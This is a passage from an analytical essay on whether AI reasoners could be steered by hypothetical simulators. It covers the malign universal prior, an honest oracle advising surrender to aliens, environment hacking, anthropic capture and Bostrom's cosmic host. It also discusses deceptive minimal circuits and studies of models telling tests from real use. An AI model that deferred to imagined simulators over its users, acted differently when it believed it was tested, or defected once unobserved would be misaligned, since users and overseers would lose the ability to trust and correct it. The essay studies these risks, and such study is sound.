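Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason. He thought the universal prior was a correct way to reason. On that view, if the prior makes a simulation likely, then a simulation *is* likely. A user who takes the simulators' wishes into account would be acting sensibly, and there would be no attack to defend against.

Vanessa Kosoy's review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses a story to show what is wrong with this. Seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being, whom they call the Holy One, to save their world. The Holy One has no memories and a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. It finds that repairing the world is easy, but it still wonders why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid or a random clump of water. The laws of the wizards' world don't explain this, but the hypothesis that somebody is simulating the world from the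 Holy One's point of view explains it very well. So the Holy One decides that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to do what they want.

Kosoy calls a reasoner of this kind *cartesian*. Its hypotheses have to predict its own observations, so each one needs a "bridge rule" that connects a physical world to what the reasoner sees. The intended hypothesis needs a longer bridge rule than the simulators' hypothesis does, because it has to pick out one observer. A reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses and is intelligent enough to work out what simulators might want may then favor the simulators' hypothesis. Xu had partly blamed the strange notion of simplicity in Solomonoff's prior, but Kosoy thinks that any sufficiently powerful cartesian reasoner is at risk.

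The milkmaid helps show why the Holy One's conclusion is suspicious. She lives in the same world and could learn the same facts about it, but she has much less reason to think that anyone is simulating her, since simulators would gain little from doing so. Kosoy contrasts this with evidence that anyone could recognise. If the exact value of some physical constant made sense only as the value that simulators like to use, it would be reasonable for anyone, including the milkmaid, to believe in the simulators.

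A commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident of any argument like the Holy One's, and asked why a very intelligent AI would accept it if Kosoy didn't. She replied that people find it unconvincing because nobody has yet worked out which universes contain simulators and what those simulators want. She also said the argument could be convincing from the AI's position but not from the user's, so the user's scepticism doesn't guarantee that the AI will reject it.

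In April 2025, Wyeth reported that he had partly changed his mind after discussions at a conference, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat. He now says the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that it is "running on a computer". A person who builds a predictor knows that the data come from a sensor attached to a machine, since anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. Under the universal prior, this fact takes many bits to specify, and a hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers saves many of those bits.

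The invented example shows how large this effect could be. The intended hypothesis lost by 450 bits to 400 there, having spent 150 on locating the sensor, while the simulators spent only 60 on choosing the user. Suppose a reasoner took it for granted that it was advising somebody on an important decision, and weighted the possible users as the simulators do. The intended hypothesis would then need at most 60 bits to pick out this user, since she is one of the users in a single universe and the simulators choose from all of them. It would total at most 360 bits against the simulators' 400, so a 50-bit deficit would become a lead of at least 40. (Whether anyone can build such a reasoner is a separate matter.)

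So the claim that the prior is right fails, at least for the universal prior, because some of the weight that prior gives to simulators comes from leaving out something its users know.

### Wyeth's conditions

Wyeth still doubts that the argument works. He concludes only that it has no obvious logical flaw, and he lists what would have to be true of the simulators' universe:

- Its laws and starting conditions are simple.
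- Intelligent life evolves there without anyone writing it into the program. If a program could specify intelligence directly, it could use that to point to the user's predictor and wouldn't need the simulators.
- This happens fairly early, because a program may need too many bits to point to a very late time. (Abram Demski noticed this one.)
- The inhabitants care a lot about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
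- They have a great deal of computing power.
- They can coordinate with other civilisations that are trying the same thing, if they have to.

The user's universe must also be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators will need far more simulations to include it. If the simulators rely on threats, its inhabitants must be able to work out something about them, since people can't obey wishes they know nothing about. This isn't necessary in the sealed-room case, where the prediction itself contains the message.

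The six conditions on the simulators' universe weaken the argument less than their number suggests. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being met, independently of the others, one universe in a million would meet them all. That is a penalty of about 20 bits for the simulators, which is small when estimates of the program lengths differ by hundreds or thousands of bits. The conditions would defeat the argument only if one of them almost never held. The need to evolve early seems the most likely to be that condition, though simulators could avoid it if some late times have very short descriptions, as Xu suggests.

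Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" He thinks that even if all his conditions hold, the simulators don't start far ahead of the alternatives, and they lose weight over time. He isn't sure whether the question matters for alignment, because any real robot would have to use an approximation, and the argument may not apply to it.

### Malign, but does it matter?

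It is possible to accept Christiano's conclusion and not worry about it. abramdemski's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of posts on the subject, includes one by Charlie Steiner from 2022 with the title *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*

Christiano himself has said that a malign universal prior is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He argues that the problem arises only if a system is much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, which designers should want to avoid anyway. A predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than it is uses its computing power very poorly, because it could have used the same resources to be that smart itself.

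Kosoy disagreed, arguing that an AI wouldn't have to run the simulators because it could reason about them in the abstract, estimate what they want and act accordingly, without wasting anything. Christiano accepted that this is less pathological, but still thought it a poor way to learn about the world compared with directly learning whatever those other agents would have learned.

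## Could an agent that is trying to help still be steered?

An AI that reasons about simulators in the abstract, as Kosoy describes, can be steered without using the universal prior if it takes seriously the possibility that somebody is running many copies of it. In 2024 David Matolcsi based a version of Christiano's argument on that possibility alone. In his story, an AI that is always honest still gives its makers disastrous advice.

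### The oracle's advice

People have built a superintelligent oracle that always does its best to predict the observable results of their decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and humanity must fight or give in. People ask the oracle how likely humanity's President, looking back in ten years, is to approve of each choice.

By any normal calculation they should fight, because they would almost certainly win and the demands are costly and unjust. But the oracle keeps thinking:

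1. A simulation that contains only an oracle and its inputs is cheap to run. For every real oracle facing a momentous question there could be millions of simulated ones, so it is probably one of those.
2. A natural reason to run such simulations is to influence real oracles that reason in this way.
3. Human values look rather unusual, and the aliens' values are probably more common among civilisations that could run simulations. The simulators therefore probably want the aliens to win.
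4. If the oracle advises war, the simulators will show it a President who regrets the war. If it advises concession, they will show it a President who is pleased.

The oracle answers that giving in is more likely to lead to approval. A real oracle with the same inputs reasons the same way and gives the same answer, so real people give up planets.

A commenter called the first step an elementary mistake, but Matolcsi disagreed because most beings in the oracle's position are in simulations. The oracle is reporting what it expects to observe, as its makers asked, and isn't trying to please anyone.

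The third step is the most speculative, but the oracle can manage with very little knowledge of the simulators. Suppose it gives itself a 91% chance of being simulated, the figure that SIA produced for the thousand copies earlier, and that every simulator intervenes. Suppose also that a real President would approve of war with a probability of 90% and of concession with a probability of 10%. If 55% of the simulators favour the aliens and 45% favour the humans, the chances of approval are

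$$\begin{aligned}
\text{concession:}\quad & 0.09\times 0.10 + 0.91\times 0.55 \approx 51\%\\
\text{war:}\quad & 0.09\times 0.90 + 0.91\times 0.45 \approx 49\%
\end{aligned}$$

So a slight lean among the simulators outweighs an overwhelming case for war. If they were equally likely to favour either side, the case for war would prevail. Another commenter thought they were equally likely, because no amount of computing power would reveal what simulators value. Matolcsi has little confidence in the oracle's guess about the aliens. But he pointed out that the preferences of possible simulators wouldn't cancel out on one question, because all of them would like people to hand power to an AI that works out what the possible simulators value and then serves those values.

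### What replaces the universal prior

In Christiano's version, the simulators have influence because their universe has a short description, whereas in Matolcsi's version they have it because their universe is large and has the resources to run many simulations. Its laws of physics could be the same as ours, so Matolcsi's version doesn't depend on whether life can evolve in a tiny program, or whether anyone can control the cells that the program outputs. No computer can run the universal prior, but that doesn't matter either, because the oracle only has to make sensible guesses about who else exists.

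The choice between SSA and SIA also matters less. In the earlier example, SSA gave the AI only a 1% chance of being simulated because the copies probably didn't exist. In a large enough universe, somebody almost certainly runs them. If there are 1,000 simulated oracles for each real one, even an SSA reasoner that counts only observers in its own situation will conclude that it is almost certainly simulated.

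Matolcsi's argument still needs a prior, though. In an infinite universe there are infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so saying that most are simulated means nothing without a way to weight them. Matolcsi accepts this and notes that the universal prior is one way to do so. He considers the original argument a special case of his own, and perhaps the more rigorous of the two, but thinks it has led people to argue about side issues.

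### The farmer's complaint

Matolcsi offers two diagnoses of what went wrong. One is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence about where they are. As the aliens take over his planet, a poor farmer asks the oracle why it betrayed them. The oracle explains about the simulation, and the farmer objects that nobody who wanted to influence oracles would bother to simulate a destitute farmer's life in such detail, so surely this is the real world, or a full simulation run for other reasons.

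The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. But it has only heard him say a few sentences, and a simulator could produce those without simulating the rest of him. He knows that he has a whole life, but he can't prove it to the oracle.

The same doubt would undermine an assistant's good intentions, because an assistant that reasoned this way could care deeply about its user and still believe that she probably exists only as the text it is reading.

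If the designers get the oracle to assume that the humans are as real as it is, it will ignore simulations that contain only itself, and its estimates should match the farmer's. Matolcsi doesn't think this is enough, because a civilisation could still simulate everyone on Earth using few resources relative to what it would gain by influencing the future of an entire universe. The oracle and the farmer might therefore both have good reason to think they were in such a simulation.

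### Probabilities and stakes

His other diagnosis, which he considers more important, is that the humans asked for the wrong thing. They asked how likely the President was to approve, but choosing well matters far more if the aliens are real than if the humans are in a simulation. The real border would determine the fate of large parts of the universe, while a simulated one would affect only whatever space the simulators have set aside.

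Let p be the probability that the AI is simulated, S the amount at stake in its decision if it is real, and s the amount at stake if it is simulated. It should act as if it were real whenever

$$(1-p)\,S > p\,s$$

Suppose the AI has a 9% chance of being in the real world and a 91% chance of being in a simulation, with a million times more at stake in the real world. Weighted by the stakes, the real world counts for 0.09 × 1,000,000 = 90,000 and the simulation for 0.91. The real world therefore makes up about 99.999% of what matters, so the AI should advise war even though it thinks the President is slightly less likely to approve of the war than of giving in. The stakes need to be only about ten times larger in the real world for the AI to act as if it were there.

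Running more copies doesn't necessarily help the simulators. If there were a million simulated oracles for each real one, the real one would need a million times as much at stake just to balance the odds. But simulators with fixed space and computing power have to divide them among the copies, so doubling the number of copies roughly halves what is at stake in each and leaves the total about the same.

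Matolcsi applies this to himself. He thinks there is a fair chance that he is in a small simulation and will soon see a message in the sky thanking him for his work. If a friend offered him a $100 bet on it, he would refuse, because money would be worth almost nothing to him if he won. *When to take one box, when to take two* similarly concludes that if a simulation will end whatever its occupant does, and her own fate is all she cares about in it, she should decide on the assumption that she is real.

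An AI that is trying to help has an advantage here over the oracle, which answers the user's question as she put it. The AI can notice that she asked about the President's approval because she wants to make a good decision about real aliens, and it can advise her accordingly.

### When the stakes favour the simulators

This fix assumes that much less is at stake in simulations. Simulators can change that by offering rewards outside the simulation. In Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the simulators are humans who have survived the arrival of superintelligent AI. They simulate societies like ours in which a hostile AI takes over. If the AI leaves the people on Earth unharmed, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe.

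Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has heard of this plan. If it spares humanity, it gives up one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated, so it should spare humanity if it thinks its chance of being simulated is above one in eleven. The plan is meant to save people from an AI that doesn't care about them, but other simulators could make the same kind of offer to an AI that does. For example, they could promise to build hospitals, or whole worlds, for people its user would want to help.

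An AI should accept such an offer only if, by its own values, the simulators give more than they take. Suppose there are n simulated copies for each real AI, and that the AI would have to give up something worth X in the real world to earn a reward worth R in each simulation. The simulators give nR in total, so the AI should accept only if nR is greater than X. Nate Soares made a similar point against people who hoped to get half the universe from a hostile AI by offering its simulated copies less than half. Matolcsi regards a sufficiently generous offer as a fair deal that should influence an AI's decision, and he contrasts it with the oracle, which gave everything away for a pleasing observation.

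How easily simulators can steer an AI depends on what it values, and an AI that serves people may be more vulnerable. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) distinguishes goals that an agent can nearly satisfy from goals that it can't. An agent that always wants more paperclips has so much to gain in the real world that it may ignore a high probability of being simulated. An agent whose goal has an upper limit has less to gain there and more reason to cooperate with simulators.

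Human goals are often of the limited kind. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, observes that we would much rather be certain of having one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. A million times the resources may therefore be worth only a few times as much to a user. If they are worth five times as much, the two sides of the comparison come to 0.45 and 0.91, and an AI with a 91% chance of being simulated should act as if it were. (This assumes that she cares about simulated people as much as real ones. If she cares only about the real world, simulators can influence her AI only by offering something there.)

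Weighing stakes also requires a prior. As one commenter told Matolcsi, the AI can't calculate the effects of its choices without first deciding how much each possible world counts. The commenter thought that people choose those weights much as they choose their ethics. Matolcsi thinks there may be an objective answer to discover.

### Mistaking who the user is

In the argument so far, the simulators influence what the AI expects to happen. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky described how they might also influence whom it tries to help. He called this "probable environment hacking".

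Suppose the designers want an AI to do what its programmers mean rather than what they literally type. The AI has to find the programmers in its environment, model them and work out what they want. It might identify them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. Suppose it then comes to believe that a distant superintelligence is running many copies of it and causes the keystrokes in most of the situations it might be in. The AI concludes that its programmer is probably the superintelligence and starts to do what the superintelligence wants.

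Yudkowsky expected this to happen by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about the causes of what it senses using "naturalized induction" or something similar. This is a way of learning for an embedded reasoner, which regards itself and its sensors as part of the physical world.
- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably care what happens in our part of the universe and use a logical decision theory. An agent with such a theory chooses as if it were also settling what any accurate model of it will choose.
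- Its preferences are of a kind that others can redirect by changing what it believes about its environment.

The second condition explains how a superintelligence could influence the AI without sending a signal, through the AI's own model of it. If the AI models it well, the superintelligence can choose to run the copies, knowing that the AI will predict this and change its behaviour. Running the copies would take a tiny fraction of the resources it could gain by controlling everything that an AI like ours could ever reach. The superintelligence would prefer that the AI expect the copies without anyone having to run them.

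Because of the first condition, embedded reasoning may not solve the problem. An AI that thinks carefully about the physical causes of its inputs can conclude that the cause is a simulator. This remains possible even if embedding removes the advantage that simulators get because the universal prior does not account for where its data come from. Yudkowsky suggested safeguards, chiefly keeping the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all.

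Weighing the stakes doesn't obviously help. The AI would have to compare the stakes for its user if the AI is real with the stakes for the superintelligence if it isn't. If it is trying to serve its user's values but doesn't know who its user is, it doesn't know which values to use in the comparison.

### Is it still intent-aligned?

An assistant that believed Matolcsi's oracle and passed on its advice would still meet the definition of intent alignment. It would be trying to do what its user wants, but with a false belief about how to do it, like the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges.

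Yudkowsky's AI is harder to classify. If "what H wants" is read *de dicto*, as a description, an AI can be mistaken about H's wants and still be trying to do what H wants, but this AI is mistaken about who H is. It is like an assistant who has never met her employer and takes instructions by phone. If a stranger starts calling, imitating the employer's voice, and she faithfully does whatever he says, it is unclear whether she is trying to do what her employer wants.

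If "her employer" is also a description, meaning whoever employs her, then she is still trying to serve her employer but has been wrong about who that is. On this reading, the captured AI remains intent-aligned even though it works entirely for somebody else. If "H" instead refers to one particular woman, the AI is no longer aligned with her because it has stopped trying to do what she wants, even though its beliefs have changed and its motives have not.

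Christiano's definition doesn't settle which reading is right. On one reading, an intent-aligned AI might not be working for its user at all. On the other, a bad prior can make an aligned AI misaligned, so some of an AI's beliefs affect its alignment and not just its competence. That reading seems better for anyone who wants the word "aligned" to reassure users, but under it designers can't achieve intent alignment without considering what the AI will believe about its own situation.

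### A trick meant for hostile AIs

The idea of steering an AI through its beliefs about simulation began as a proposal for protecting people. In 2007 Rolf Nelson posted it to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined an AI that will destroy humanity in 2040 as a side effect of calculating some number to 400 decimal places. He proposed publicly promising now that, if humanity gets a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to recreate the hostile one with the same beliefs and inputs. He would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish if it didn't. A real hostile AI that has read the promise can't tell whether it is the copy, so it may decide to spare humanity.

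The Dr Evil story is an earlier version with a human target. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr Evil's enemies try to stop him from destroying the Earth by creating a perfect duplicate of him and threatening to torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, replies that the principle behind this equal division mistakenly treats uncertainty as risk.

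Elga wasn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr Evil could have protected himself by keeping hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same mental state as his own and each facing torture if it *did* surrender. His enemies could respond with thousands and he with millions, so the fate of the Earth would depend on who made the most brains.

Nelson later came across Elga's paper and mentioned it in a blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). The blog also lists ways his own plan could fail. The AI's makers might build in an axiom that its world isn't a simulation, or its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. It might also aim never to let anyone manipulate it. Nelson thought the plan's chance of success was small but not negligible. He counted these features as obstacles, but designers worried about Christiano's simulators might want some of them.

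Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, anthropic capture, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, he listed it among ways to limit what an AI can do, along with confining it and setting tripwires. The AI suspects it is in a simulation and tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward.

Whether believing in a simulation makes an AI protect anyone depends on who it thinks the simulators are. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes teaching AI systems that the world is a simulation meant to develop humanity, so that they expect rewards for protecting people. It cites the economist Robin Hanson in saying that belief in a simulation doesn't by itself make anyone kinder. Hanson argued that people who might be in one should live more for today, be more entertaining and care less about others.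 Nelson relied on humans to run the simulations and on the AI to guess that they would. Matolcsi's oracle believes in simulations just as firmly but guesses that the simulators have other values, so it sides with the aliens.

### Deferring on purpose

Yudkowsky treats the influence of distant superintelligences as a security problem. Bostrom has since argued that it may sometimes be right to give them what they want. His 2024 draft supposes that there is a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. It might consist of simulators, advanced alien civilisations, superintelligent AIs or gods. Bostrom thinks that a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. For example, we may be in a simulation, or the universe may be infinite and contain every kind of civilisation.

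The host could influence places it can't reach in much the same way as Christiano's simulators. It bases what happens in the places it controls on how it predicts people elsewhere will act, and those people take this into account if they care what happens in the places the host controls. Over time, the host's members may have settled on norms for getting along.

Bostrom argues that we would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms. It would be prudent because the host may affect things we care about. The moral reasons are like those in everyday life. For example, a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment should respect the others' wish to keep the window open, even if she is strong enough to close it, and a visitor should follow the rules of the house. The host may also know more about morality than we do, as it presumably does about most things. Bostrom concludes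 that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest, and that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be both wrong and unwise.

This could conflict with intent alignment. Bostrom thinks the host might be glad for us to solve the alignment problem, but only if the resulting AI is friendly enough to the host. He also suggests that an AI the host would find acceptable may be technically easier to build than one fully aligned with what humans want. In the extreme case, an AI aligned with the host would shut itself down if it believed the host preferred it not to exist, whatever its users thought.

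The host's norms are much harder to learn than the rules of a house. The passengers on the train have said that they want the window open, but nobody has heard from the host. Bostrom admits that we often don't know what its norms require. He suggests that we could keep our options open until we know more, but warns that the norms may also require something of us now. The moral examples also don't show that we owe anything to whoever runs the most copies of an AI. If simulators gained their influence by winning Elga's race to make brains, they would have power over the AI but no obvious right to its obedience.

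Even if Bostrom is right, he addresses his reasons to people, who can consider them and decide whether to defer. An AI trying to do what its users want could explain the case for deference and let them choose. Matolcsi's farmer, by contrast, hears the oracle's reasons only when the aliens are already taking over his planet.

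## Does the worry apply to trained neural networks?

The oracles and assistants in these stories are imaginary. Real AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes down a prior for a neural network. A network's weights are a large set of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit the data. As in the example of huskies on snow, many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The network's architecture, its random starting point and the training algorithm determine which setting training reaches. Researchers call the resulting tendency to learn some functions rather than others an inductive bias, and it acts as a prior.

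Choosing a network's weights at random can make some functions more likely than others, as a network small enough to check by hand shows. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its weights w₁ and w₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and a third weight, b, is −½ or ½. The network outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, and 0 otherwise. Of the 18 possible settings, four always output 1, four always output 0, and the other ten each compute a different function. If the setting is chosen uniformly at random, the network is therefore four times as likely to compute "always 1" as "1 unless x₁ is 1".

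Now suppose the output in the data is 1 when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1. Six weight settings fit this data, and four of them always output 1. A learner that redrew its weights until they fit would end up with "always output 1" two times in three. The rule "output 1 if the inputs match" also fits, but no weight setting computes it, so this learner can never reach it.

Redrawing a network's weights at random until it fits the data is Bayes' rule with the random draw as the prior. Real training uses gradient descent from one starting point, so the result also depends on which functions are easy to reach from there. Nobody can list the functions that billions of weights might compute, which makes a real network's prior hard to inspect. Part of the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assumes that dangerous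 predictors are rare under the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn.

### What carries over

Christiano's argument needs a search that includes programs of any running time, and a network does only a fixed amount of computation for each output. It can't run a universe until life evolves. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano himself blamed the trouble with Solomonoff's method on "too much compute". The other steps survive to varying degrees:

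| Step | Universal prior | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival hypotheses fit the data equally well | yes | yes |
| Simple hypotheses get more weight | by definition | probably, but nobody knows exactly how much |
| A civilisation evolves inside a hypothesis | possible | no |
| Something inside has goals of its own | the civilisation | possibly a process that training produced |
| It predicts correctly until an important decision | possible | possible |
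| The reasoner suspects that simulators control its data | follows from the weights of the programs | only if it learns to reason about its own situation |

Training scores a network on its outputs, so a process that predicts well to further its own goals gets the same score as one that predicts equally well without such goals. Whether a network would contain such a process is a separate question. Christiano tried to isolate it by asking what happens when computation is as scarce as possible.

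### The smallest circuit

A Boolean circuit connects simple logic gates without loops, so each gate runs once and a smaller circuit does less computation. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", by which he meant a process with its own goals that predicts well only while doing so serves those goals.

Paul Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a prediction problem couldn't contain a daemon, a subprocess with goals of its own. A daemon has to use gates to work out whether to predict well, and a circuit that predicted well without making that decision would be smaller. This is hard to prove, because cryptography could scramble a daemon's workings so thoroughly that no efficient procedure would find the smaller circuit.

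Some problems also involve agents. The smallest circuit that predicts an opponent's moves may well contain a model of the opponent, including its goals. Christiano wanted to set such problems aside, but another commenter gave an example that was harder to dismiss. Evolution gave humans a liking for tasty food, and following it takes far less computation than working out from scratch how to leave the most descendants. A minimal circuit might likewise save gates by pursuing a simpler goal, and keep pursuing it in environments where it no longer helped.

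Christiano agreed that this was important. He thought that goals of this kind were much more likely to arise than a daemon that predicts well in order to survive, but also much easier to deal with, since people can test a system in a wide range of situations. A daemon that wants to survive would watch for the first chance to defect without its testers noticing.

Evan Hubinger later argued that minimal circuits can be deceptive, given two assumptions:

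1. Some collection of tasks is so varied that the cheapest way to solve them all is to learn. Each task might be to classify an image given some labelled examples. The circuit searches for a rule that fits the examples and then applies it.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a rule that behaves deceptively.

If we combine the tasks into one large problem, the smallest circuit that solves it is the one that searches for rules, so on at least one input it will find and run the deceptive rule. The rules it finds need not be minimal, even though the circuit as a whole is.

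The result is conditional, and nobody has proved that natural tasks satisfy its assumptions. A sceptic can argue that the smallest circuit would have good rules built in and wouldn't need to search. The proof also doesn't use any property specific to deception, so it would work equally well for any other flaw a search might introduce.

A later commenter on Christiano's post found the argument reasonably convincing but questioned whether the preference for small circuits was to blame, since the inner search causes the trouble. If designers had a safe search method that worked as well as the unsafe one, evaluators who understood its advantages would put more trust in predictions made with it, and training on their judgements would push the circuit to search safely too. The commenter thought it "totally unclear" whether this could work.

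Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity. His example was weight sharing, in which a network uses the same weights in several places. So the argument is a reason not to rely on limited computation alone for safety, but it isn't evidence that any trained network contains a daemon.

### A predictor that suspects a simulation

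A network that learns to reason about where its data come from can be influenced by an adversary even if the network doesn't contain one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers this possibility for language models. It treats a language model as a predictor of the world as seen through "cameras", meaning the whole process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. On this view, the predictor treats a prompt as words the cameras have recorded, infers what the world must be like for those words to appear, and continues them accordingly.

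They described two ways in which such a predictor might come to assign a high probability to its data being simulated. The probability might be high from the start, for example because the predictor expects a future superintelligence to run many simulations of it to influence its predictions. Or an improbable prompt might raise the probability. Either way, the predictor could start predicting that the simulators will suddenly alter the world, and they could then obtain almost any prediction by choosing what to alter.

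Adding facts to the prompt that point to the real world doesn't solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, a fact lowers the odds of a simulation only if it is less likely to appear in a simulation than in reality. Simulators who copy the real world faithfully can include anything that people could observe, so the odds don't change.

An improbable fact in a prompt can make a predictor assign a higher probability to being in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues considered prompts in which a random number generator produces one particular number, as a way to get predictions about a world where nobody acts on the predictor's output. Suppose the predictor starts with a 1% probability of being in a simulation, the number has a one-in-a-million chance of coming up in reality, and simulators would arrange it one time in a hundred. Seeing the number then raises the probability of a simulation from 1% to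 about 99%.

People can avoid this by using only likely prompts, but that makes the predictor much less useful, since a prompt asking for a solution to a famous unsolved problem is improbable. Likely prompts also don't lower the probability of simulation that the predictor starts with. People could lower the probability it assigns to a hostile AI being behind its data by setting the prompt in the past, before such AIs existed. Hubinger and colleagues found no similar way to lower the probability of simulation.

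Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the danger depends on how the predictor represents its cameras. If it represents them as specific physical devices, it will predict what those devices would record, and a simulated camera is a different device. If it treats the source of its data as an open question, as Solomonoff induction does, the possible sources include simulated ones. Training doesn't reward a network for representing simulated sources, so it might never learn to. But if it learns a very general way of searching for explanations, that search will include simulated sources as a side effect. Hubinger and colleagues thought that confidence on this point would probably require tools for inspecting what a network has learned.

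The paper is now dated in some respects. Its examples came from GPT-3.5, and it already expressed uncertainty about whether a language model still counts as a pure predictor after further training on human feedback. Developers now train models to carry out long tasks as agents. Later experiments have mostly measured whether models can tell that they are being tested, which is easier to study.

### Telling tests from real use

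The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them up to five yes-or-no questions about each. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

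The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and within each of the three commercial families, the newest model beat the older ones. The scores partly reflect which AI was in the conversation. All the models rated real conversations with Claude as more natural than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models, and the AI's identity explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

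Li and colleagues think their method gives an upper limit on what models would detect by themselves. That assumes the models answer honestly, which the researchers didn't test. They also didn't measure whether a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody has raised the subject, or acts on its conclusion.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the internal activity of six open-weight models. They took sixteen pairs of prompts, in which one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in internal activity to get a direction along which they could measure other prompts. At each model's best layer, this measurement separated real conversations from test questions with a score above 0.7, but in some models it did worse than chance at other layers.

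When the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. The few answers that did contain a sign weren't reliably the ones with the strongest internal signal. But when the researchers artificially strengthened this signal, the models they tried this on mentioned testing more often.

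Olmo's developers publish versions of their models from several stages of training, and the distinction was already present before any training to be an assistant. This suggests that models learn it from ordinary text. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the internal signal grows with size across 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights.

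Some commercial models have voiced suspicions of being tested much more often. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess how well aligned one leading model was, because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

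### Whether it changes what they do

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts covered all 32 combinations of five varying facts, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims. Each model rated each combination ten times with an extra opening sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", and ten times without it.

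The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and each model's average fell by between 5 and 27 points. The probability of success had the largest effect on ratings in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 models with it. This change happened mainly because success and public support at home counted for less, not because all the models gave civilian victims more weight.

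Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The experiment can't separate the effect of the word "tested" from that of the words "human values", so the models may have treated the sentence as a request for humane answers and obeyed it, which wouldn't require any belief about their situation. Better evidence comes from experiments cited by Li and colleagues, in which altering the internal signal changed the models' behaviour on safety tests.

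Another experiment comes a little closer to the idea of a simulation, because it varied whether the situation was described as real. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes giving harmful requests to 35 models under several framings. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points in a few models, while calling it real or graded tended to lower it by 5 or 6 points. Most models barely reacted, and only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect.

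These experiments show only that a model's beliefs about its situation can affect its conduct, which Matolcsi's and Yudkowsky's stories also require. The beliefs in the experiments were about being tested by developers. Developers test their models constantly, and a model can learn about this from ordinary text. None of the experiments gave a model any reason to think about distant simulators in another universe, or to serve them.

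### Asking models about anthropics

A few people have asked language models anthropic questions directly, but only informally. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a blog post from early 2026, reports that seven leading models all answered 1/3 to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which is the answer that follows from SIA. The author asked each model only a few times and warned that the wording may have influenced the results. Claude could sometimes be persuaded to give a version of the 1/2 answer. The models may agree simply because 1/3 is the more common answer in their training text.

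*Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically* describes a May 2026 conversation in which sphelps asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was that the conversation was a test. Claude's estimate was 35%. The question sounded like a test, but the user's files contained what looked like months of real work. Asked to apply SIA, Claude guessed that such questions come up about a thousand times as often in tests as in real use, which would make a test 99.9% likely. It rejected this figure because few testers would invent months of files, and settled on 45%.

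Claude described this as correcting SIA by choosing a narrower reference class. But SIA counts only observers in one's own situation, and the files were part of Claude's situation, so SIA never implied 99.9%. The counts were also guesses, and Claude had changed its answer by ten points after one follow-up question. Before that question, Claude had said it could hardly tell a curious researcher from a formal test and that this was a reason to behave the same way in both cases, but a single conversation can't show whether it would.

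## Can a reasoner be designed to resist this influence?

Designers have several ways to make a reasoner harder for simulators to steer, but most work only if the reasoner's prior is already fairly good.

### Charging for computation

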